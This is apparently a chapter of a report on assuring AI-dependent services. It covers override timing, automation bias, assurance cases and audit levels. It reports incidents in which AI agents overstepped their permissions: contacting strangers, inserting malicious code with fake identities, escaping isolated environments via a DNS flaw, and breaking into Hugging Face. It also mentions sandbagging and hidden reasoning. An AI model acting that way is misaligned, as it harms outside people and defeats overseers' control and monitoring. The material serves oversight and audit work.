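The override works with four minutes to spare on the quiet night, but fails when the operator has learned to distrust the alarm. A faster model would not help, but the company could let the operator close the valve as soon as the alarm sounds and investigate afterwards, which would cut the totals to 19 and 29 minutes. Closing the valve first is sensible if the tanks beyond it hold enough treated water to supply customers for the next hour.

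It also depends on how many alarms are false. If the detector gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of hours, the operator will hear roughly 88 false alarms a year. With one real overdose a year, about one alarm in 89 is real, and operators would soon find closing the valve every time a nuisance and avoid it.

People can take longest to understand what is happening when the automation has surprised them. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly that the switches on its wheels did not register the ground, so the software kept the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, from deploying. The pilots wrongly assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and quickly increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

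Some AI components act too fast for any override to stop them. An agent can delete thousands of records before an administrator has read the first alert. The organisation then has to require approval beforehand or delay the harm, for example by keeping deleted records recoverable for a week. This delay extends the time available to intervene from seconds to days without slowing the agent's other work.

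### Automation bias

A time budget is based on the assumption that people will reach the right conclusion given enough time. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence, makes this less likely. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft with or without a computer that warned them of problems. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of events. Students whose computer gave no warning of those events responded correctly to only 59 per cent. When the computer gave wrong instructions, students followed about 65 per cent of them, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

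Experts are vulnerable too, not only students. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans and gave them suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
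| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Neither experiment took place in a control room, so the figures do not transfer directly to the water plant, but they are a strong reason not to assume that an operator will catch 99 of every 100 errors. Plant operators who did as well as the students would miss 41 of every 100.

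The plant can measure this in a simulator by inserting wrong recommendations at times the operators do not expect. It can also give them evidence that does not come from the model, such as a hand-held chlorine test. Asking them to approve every command would probably make things worse, because a model that changes the dose every five minutes would generate 96 requests in an eight-hour shift, nearly all of them routine. The plant could let the model make small changes alone and require approval only for changes of more than, say, a fifth of the dose.

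### Guidance for operational technology and agents

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), CISA and eight partner agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for physical equipment. They say that predictive models are typically used in the layers close to the equipment, and language models in business systems that work on exported data.

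They advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Operators should also set thresholds at which a system reverts to conventional automation, such as the plant's backup controller, or to manual control. Where possible, the plant should send data to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back into the plant. This arrangement suits a model that predicts when a pump will need repair, but not one that sets the dose.

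CISA and its partners also warn that staff may lose manual skills and that false alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes. The guidance thus relies on human judgement while describing how AI weakens it. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. They do not say how fast or accurate a human supervisor has to be, so each operator has to work that out with drills.

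The May 2026 guidance on agents is stricter about delegation, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it also calls for human approval wherever errors would have serious consequences, such as before resetting systems or deleting critical records. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that human oversight matters most where agents' actions may affect sensitive information or operational systems.

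On this advice, a water company should not let a language-model agent control its chlorine. A narrow predictive model with a cap, a backup and a supervisor is easier to defend, though the company would still have to show that it needs AI. CISA suggests asking first whether an established technology would do.

### Actions nobody requested

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, obtained direct evidence of unrequested actions in July 2026, while running a hacking exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept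 it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unrequested actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real. The runs were not fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

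The incident is more useful as evidence about permissions. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and some used it to contact strangers. A permission allows every action it makes possible, whatever the reason for granting it. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The constraint about models that outgrow their safeguards would have required AISI to review that decision.

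The time budget also failed at the first step, detection. The unrequested actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that the most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detection after the fact will not be enough.

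Stopping the agents did not undo what they had done. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. A stop procedure for an agent should therefore include a list of everything it has created or changed outside the organisation.

The three break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations show how differently models can respond when they are wrong about their situation. Anthropic found them in a review of 141,006 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The prompt had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its target seemed real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model worked out that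 the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The count of three in 141,006 runs does not show how often a model would stop once it had reached a real system, because most runs presumably never gave it the opportunity.

An organisation should therefore test what an agent's permissions allow, as well as what the agent normally does with them. Testers can forge tool calls, as in a penetration test, to find out whether the agent's account can delete logs or contact an outside address. They can also withdraw a permission halfway through a task to see whether the agent can still use it, because the Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that some systems check permissions only at start-up.

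Finally, testers should set some tasks that the agent cannot complete within its permissions. The agent passes such a task if it reports that it cannot finish and leaves everything outside the task unchanged. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had no legitimate way to finish, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage models to overstep. Some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed, so testers should include solvable tasks too.

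## Assurance cases: joining the evidence into one argument

The assessment described so far produces an inventory, a hazard analysis, attack success rates, and results from fallback exercises and permission tests. A manager still has to work out whether this evidence shows that the service is safe enough to run. An assurance case sets out that reasoning in a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

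*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces assurance cases to the 1970s, when safety cases first had to include an argument for why a system's design and tests made it safe. In the 1990s engineers began to organise the argument around explicit claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, in which developers would have to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

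### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the pump never adds more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre". Evidence is a record of an observation or experiment, such as measurements from a test rig. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.

Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). They differ mainly in vocabulary. GSN users call a claim a "goal" and an argument a "strategy".

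A defeater is a stated reason to doubt part of the case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim or is irrelevant to it, for example because the testers ran the pump at only one flow rate. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log showing that the pump added 6 milligrams.

The people responsible for the case can show that a doubt is mistaken, or change the system or the argument to remove it. Otherwise they have to record it as a residual doubt and decide whether to accept it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day. If the doubt concerns only the speed of detection, the developer might treat it as residual and weigh the evidence that monitoring detects attacks at all. That is reasonable only if the rest of the argument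 does not depend on the one-day limit.

Some practitioners measure confidence in an assurance case by counting the defeaters, or doubts, that they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score written as 7|10 when seven of an argument's ten defeaters are resolved. The score does not show how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. An author could also raise ten trivial doubts, answer them all and report 10|10. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and recommends recording each doubt's possible impact, the assumptions behind it and the reason for including or dismissing it.

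### AMLAS and Assurance 2.0

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, produces a safety case for a machine-learning component as engineers build it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Translate them into requirements that developers can test on a model.
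3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Install it in the system and test the two together.

For a driverless car, the first stage might require the component to locate pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. In the second stage, this becomes a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. At the end of each stage, the engineers write part of the argument from a ready-made pattern. If they find a failure in one stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

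*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that triggers emergency braking for pedestrians, and reports that the method yields 34 pieces of safety evidence. Producing that evidence takes a lot of work, most of which requires access to the data and the training process, and a firm that rents a language model has neither. Hawkins and colleagues wrote the method mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and they limit it to the component. The safety case for the component assumes that the requirements from the first stage are correct, and the case for the whole system has to justify that assumption.

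Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, covers any kind of system and is stricter about the reasoning. They want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. For example, an argument that goes through a list of hazards one by one also needs evidence that the list is complete. They also require a systematic search for defeaters. By their criterion, an assurance case is good enough when its authors have dealt with every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

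An assurance case can build its argument from five kinds of step. One attaches evidence to a claim, and another calculates a value. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, concretion makes a vague term precise, and substitution applies a claim about one thing to an equivalent one, such as from a tested copy to the live system. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds reusable templates called theories. A firm that has worked out how to test a permission check properly can reuse the template for the next one.

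### A case for one claim

The security operations centre with the alert-handling assistant wants to claim that nothing closes a high-severity alert without an analyst's approval. The claim needs a precise definition of "closes". The centre includes merging an alert with another as a duplicate, because that also removes the alert from view.

The centre puts a permission check, a short program with fixed rules, between the ticket database and everything that requests changes to alerts. The constructed case below has four smaller claims.

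| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Every change to an alert's status or severity goes through the permission check | Attempts to change alerts directly, from every other account, all fail | A nightly script turns out to close old alerts directly in the database | Send the script's requests through the check and repeat the test |
| B. The check refuses to close or downgrade an alert that has ever been high-severity, unless an approval for that change is on record | A test of every combination of inputs | Several permitted requests might together have a forbidden result | Examine every sequence of requests |
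| C. Only a human analyst can create an approval | Forged approvals fail; each real one needs a touch on the analyst's hardware key | An analyst might lend a colleague the key | Accept as a residual doubt, since the colleague is also a person |
| D. The live check is the one the testers examined | The two programs have the same hash | Someone could change the rules file and leave the program alone | Include the rules file in the hash |

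If all four claims are true, the top claim must be true too. A reviewer who doubts the top claim must therefore doubt at least one of the four, and can look for the problem there.

Claim B shows why searching for defeaters is worthwhile. Suppose the first version of the rule required approval only for closing an alert that is currently high-severity. Each request the check receives is one of four types (close, merge, downgrade or comment), concerns an alert of low, medium or high severity, comes from the assistant, an analyst or a script, and either has an approval or does not. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, which a computer can test in less than a second.

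The top claim could be false even if all 72 answers followed the rule, because the assistant could downgrade an alert from high to medium and then close it, and the check would permit both requests. The centre can find such routes with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. An alert here has at most 24 states, defined by which of three severities it has, whether it is open, whether it is approved, and whether it has ever been high-severity. The model checker finds the two-step route, and the centre changes the rule to the one in the table.

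### Why thousands of model tests are weaker evidence

The centre could have left out the check, told the assistant in its prompt never to close a high-severity alert on its own, and tested whether it followed the instruction. If it did so in all 3,000 runs of a test, that would show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, but only for alerts like those in the test. At 20 high-severity alerts a day, that rate could still mean up to one wrongful closure every 50 days.

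Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if *c* is false:

strength = (P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) ÷ (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the assistant never disobeys, and the alternative is that it disobeys once in 10,000 runs. A result of 3,000 clean runs is certain if the claim is true, but has a probability of 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent, if the alternative is true. The strength of this evidence is (1 − 0.74) ÷ (1 + 0.74), or about 0.15.

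For the permission check, the claim is that it gives the right answer to every combination of inputs. A properly conducted test of all the combinations would reveal any wrong answer, so the probability of a clean result if the claim were false is zero, and the strength is 1. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer ratings of low, medium and high to numbers like these, but the difference here is large enough to show in those ratings too.

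An attacker also cannot change the check's result by rewording a planted document, because the check never reads the document. Hawkins and colleagues note more generally that a component without machine learning can reduce what an assurance case has to prove about the model. Here, the top claim no longer depends on the model at all.

### What the case still assumes

The check protects only alerts that were high-severity at some point. If the detection software rates a serious intrusion as medium-severity from the start, the assistant may close the alert. The case also assumes that the database enforces its own permissions, that the hardware keys work and that no administrator switches the check off.

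The most important gap is the analyst's judgement. In the constructed penetration test of the assistant, analysts confirmed 9 of the 12 wrong downgrades that reached them. Each of the nine had a human approval, so the permission check would have let them through, and the top claim would have remained true even though the attack succeeded.

The centre therefore needs another claim, E, that analysts see enough evidence to judge each closure correctly. This claim does depend on the model, because the assistant writes the summaries and selects the evidence. The centre can support the claim with repeated tests and a stated error rate, but cannot prove it. Under the AMLAS guidance, engineers should also consider automation bias when they rely on a person to catch a component's mistakes.

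### How far formal verification reaches

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design has a stated property for every possible input. The model checker's search is a small example. A real permission system may have thousands of accounts and rules, with too many combinations to test one by one, but a solver can check all of them together. Engineers can also verify interfaces, for example by proving that the ticket tool accepts only an alert number and one of four requests, so that no text from the model can reach the database as a command.

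Proofs about learned models are possible when the models are small. In 2017, Katz and colleagues described a solver called Reluplex and used it to prove properties of neural networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. The time such proofs take can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and language models have billions of weights.

The other obstacle is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, which more computing power would not provide. "No closure without an approval on record" can be written as a formula, but nobody knows how to write one for "the summary does not mislead the analyst". A proof also applies only to the design or code it covers, so claim D would still need evidence that the live system matches that design or code.

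The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among priorities for AI security, and formal verification of security properties ninth. The ninth priority covers mechanisms that provably prevent specific actions, such as smuggling data out, which is a more realistic goal than proving that a model is safe. One co-author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, and the paper discloses that both recommendations could expand the company's market.

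### When evidence expires

Evidence about one version of a system may be worthless for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which testers use to decide whether a result is correct. The testers had validated the oracle thoroughly against the previous version, but some requirements had since changed. Bloomfield and Rushby put the strength of that validation at zero as evidence that the oracle judged results correctly against the changed requirements.

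Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. A good assurance case makes this unnecessary by showing which claims depend on which evidence. For the security assistant, the centre could agree the following in advance.

| Change | Claims to re-examine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | E | It may write more misleading summaries or follow planted text more often |
| New prompt | E | Different instructions can change what the assistant leaves out |
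| New tool | A, C and E | The tool may have its own route to the database or the approval screen |
| New data source | E | Attackers may be able to plant text in it |
| New rule in the permission check | B and D | The old tests covered the old rule |

Model updates are probably the most frequent of these changes, but they don't affect claims A to D. This is another advantage of keeping the check outside the model. A new data source would also undermine the assumption about severity ratings if the detection software used it.

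Assumptions can fail without a planned change, so each important one needs monitoring. Every night the centre can compare the closed high-severity alerts with the recorded approvals. A single closure without an approval disproves the top claim, and the centre should suspend the assistant's permission to close any alerts until it knows the cause. Other signals are less conclusive. If analysts start approving closures within five seconds, they are probably not reading the evidence. If the share of alerts rated high suddenly halves, the detection software may be at fault.

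One of OpenAI's assumptions failed during training in September 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of July's Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring. In the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The September alert is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July and knew what the replay contained.

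### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from the official review of an air accident. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case should have identified the danger. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that the safety case had left many hazards unresolved. He also found that the people who prepared it had treated the work as paperwork, because everyone assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe.

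People trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, which is called confirmation bias. A firm that wants to launch an AI service by a fixed date has an incentive to do the same. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some critics consider this bias endemic to assurance cases. Good external reviewers help, but they typically review the case only occasionally and late.

Bloomfield and Rushby respond by requiring a case's writers to consider how well each piece of evidence would fit the opposite claim. The writers can also produce a countercase, a full argument that the system lacks the claimed property. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias among the possible doubts about a case. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the organisation write its own, and call them "risk cases".

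These remedies work only if people take them seriously. A team that believes its system is safe can write a weak countercase, just as the Nimrod team wrote a weak safety case. An organisation could test its reviewers by planting a few known faults in a draft, such as a test result from the wrong version, and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Safety cases for training AI models in 2026

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, says the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that such cases could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear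 power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the guidelines. The documentation must cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company isolates the model and how it monitors it. Another member of the team then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must respond. The senior leaders who review the result, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. A plan must also be ready for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

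The dissenting report directly addresses the Nimrod criticism, and the pause plan allows for evidence expiring. But the dissenter works in the same organisation, under the same deadlines, so the individual vetoes may matter more than the dissenting report.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. A safety case usually has a broader scope. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If a bank buys access to a model, even a perfect case about the model's training would not show that the bank's own service is safe.

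The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would make a sufficient case for a very advanced system, partly because they work by listing risks. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule about lists, an argument that deals with every listed risk also needs evidence that no risk is missing, and nobody has a complete list of what a more capable model might do.

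OpenAI reported by 18 November that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of that isolated environment. These attempts are a search for rebutting defeaters, though a failed attempt shows only that those models did not find a way out.

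Outside assessors are to examine some of the claims. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the research organisation Apollo Research will assess four of them:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

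The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about reasoning, because a record of no attempts is weak evidence if attempts could go unnoticed. If Apollo finds that a model can hide its reasoning, OpenAI will have to reassess both claims.

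## Independent audit: criteria, access and levels of confidence

Unlike independent auditors, the people who write an assurance case usually work for the organisation that wants to run the system. A buyer who knows that a service passed an audit still needs to know what the auditor examined and what access the auditor had.

### Auditing the management, the system or the developer

An auditor can examine a particular AI-dependent system, the company that develops the model, or how an organisation manages its AI. Passing one kind of audit is weak evidence about what the others would find.

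ISO/IEC 42001 covers management. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose safeguards, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists safeguards to consider, and the organisation has to state which ones it uses and why. An outside certification body then checks that these arrangements exist and that people follow them. (A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certification bodies.)

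Suppose the security operations centre with the alert-handling assistant applies for a certificate. Its risk register lists indirect prompt injection, with approval by an analyst as the safeguard. A named manager owns the risk, and a committee reviews it every year. The auditor reads the minutes and training records, checks a sample of approvals, and finds everything in order, so the centre gets its certificate. Staff use the safeguard as the documents describe, but in the constructed penetration test, analysts confirmed 9 of the 12 wrong downgrades that reached them. The auditor made no mistake, because the standard covers how the centre manages its risks and sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

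The certificate still has some value as evidence that someone is responsible for the problem and has a process for acting on a bad test result. A buyer should check its scope, because a firm can certify the team that builds its customer chatbot and leave out the security operations centre.

An auditor of the assistant would inspect its permissions, repeat some of the attacks and confirm that the live settings match the ones the testers used. That audit would find the weak approval step, but it would reveal little about the model's developer, such as whether an intruder could tamper with the model before the centre used it. An auditor of the developer could look into that, but would not see the centre's prompts or its analysts.

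### The criteria available now

For audits of a particular system, three sets of criteria matter most, and they are at different stages.

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy safeguards, which US federal agencies have to use. An overlay selects safeguards from the catalogue and adapts them to one type of system. NIST planned overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, but had not finished them by October 2026. Auditors can use the catalogue today and take ideas from the draft overlays, but they should not present a draft as a settled standard.

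EN 304 223, a voluntary standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover the life cycle from design to disposal and include tracking assets, securing the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, testing, and monitoring behaviour. It is the easiest of the three to use now for auditing an AI-dependent system, because it is finished and deals specifically with AI security.

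Article 15 of the EU AI Act will legally require high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must address attacks including data poisoning, model poisoning and manipulated inputs where relevant. After this year's amendments, the article applies from December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. A model that doses drinking water could fall under it as a safety component of the water supply. The security assistant probably would not, because the Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

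An auditor cannot determine from these documents whether an attack that works in 18 per cent of runs is acceptable. The word "appropriate" in Article 15 sets no threshold, and neither does a catalogue of safeguards. The auditor can use the catalogue to check for missing safeguards, but the threshold has to come from the service's operational objectives and impact tolerance, which the operator should set before the audit begins.

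The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the development of audit protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses these ties, and the gap in audit protocols is real despite them.

### The January 2026 proposal for auditing developers

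*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing companies that develop frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. Under the plan, auditors would have access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

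The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or fraud.
- **Unintended behaviour**, such as an agent permanently deleting critical files.
- **Information security**, such as the theft of a model's weights or of customers' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. Every incident they could not place either did little harm or did not involve frontier AI. They deliberately left out slower, structural effects, including the loss of skills as people rely on AI and society's greater exposure to power cuts. A hospital or utility therefore cannot use its provider's audit as evidence about its own fallback arrangements.

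Some advocates of independent audits want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A developer's public chatbot may be well protected while an internal version has wider permissions and fewer safeguards. A finding may go out of date when someone relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, even if the model hasn't changed. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may guard its public interface carefully while leaving the servers that store its model weights exposed.

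Audits differ in depth, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. The table gives the access each level requires, what the auditor must still take on trust, and the paper's estimates of readiness and cost.

| Level | Access | Taken on trust | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions of the model, selected documents, written statements by the company; weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | Now | $300,000–600,000 |
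| 2. Moderate | Partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, incident records, staff interviews; several months | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Full access to models and training data, the right to examine any decision; several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
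| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams; continuous | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At the limited level of assurance, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the moderate level, the auditor could add that the company's own test results were reproducible and that managers followed the release procedure for this model. Auditors at either level may catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. At the high level, auditors could confirm that the company has not secretly trained another large model, provided they can account for the company's computing power. The top level is for situations where the parties expect each other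 to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at the limited level. They call the high level very difficult at present and the very high level infeasible. The dates in the table for those two levels depend on heavy investment starting soon, and they describe the cost figures as loose estimates.

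Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which deals in insurance for AI risks. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the AI Underwriting Company also helps to fund AVERI. These interests are a reason to treat the paper's forecasts of feasibility with some caution. They matter less for the levels themselves, because readers can check whether a given kind of access supports a given conclusion.

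### Reviews that keep pace with changes

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new model, a major training run or a serious incident would each trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the model's behaviour and settings.

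Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and a set of filters. If any of these changed, the certificate would drop to a lower status until an auditor had reviewed the change. Companies would have to tell auditors about changes before making them.

It is difficult to decide which changes to a system should suspend its certificate. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for how large an error has to be before it matters, but AI auditors have not agreed on any. If every new prompt suspended the certificate, customers would soon ignore the suspensions, but if only a new model did, the developer could connect a dangerous tool and keep the certificate. The operator of a particular service can make this decision more easily than a developer with thousands of customers, because the operator knows which parts of the system each of its claims depends on.

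### How access limits the conclusion

Three auditors could examine the security assistant in good faith and reach different conclusions because they have different access. The first can only send it alerts and read its answers, and can report a low failure rate for the kinds of alerts tested. The second can also read the database logs, and finds the nightly script that closes old alerts, which test alerts could not have revealed. The third also has access to the model provider, and could find out whether the model changed during the test.

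More access also helps auditors detect models that behave differently under test. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. An auditor who sees only the model's answers may be unable to tell this from real inability. Being able to examine the model's internals or retrain a copy gives the auditor a better chance.

An audit report should state what the auditor asked for and did not get. Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can when a client withholds records.

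OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, signed on 16 November 2026, are an example of such limits in a contract. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

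This resembles moderate assurance in length and access, but it covers four claims rather than the whole company. If "selected" means selected by OpenAI, Apollo cannot rule out that something important was left out. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Auditors learn less from interviews when staff are afraid to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Auditors could ask for a written guarantee that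 nobody will suffer for answering their questions.

Outsiders without a contract have even less access. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that a provider's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which deters people from looking for flaws. It recommends a safe harbour, in which the provider promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules of engagement.

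Access alone does not make a finding reliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results generalize much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more as the scope widens from a model to a system to several agents. This variation is a problem for audits of whole services or companies. A narrow test is more precise but may not address what the buyer wants to know. For a service on which people depend, a less precise finding about the service itself is usually more useful, provided the auditor reports how uncertain it is.

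More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### The risks of letting auditors in

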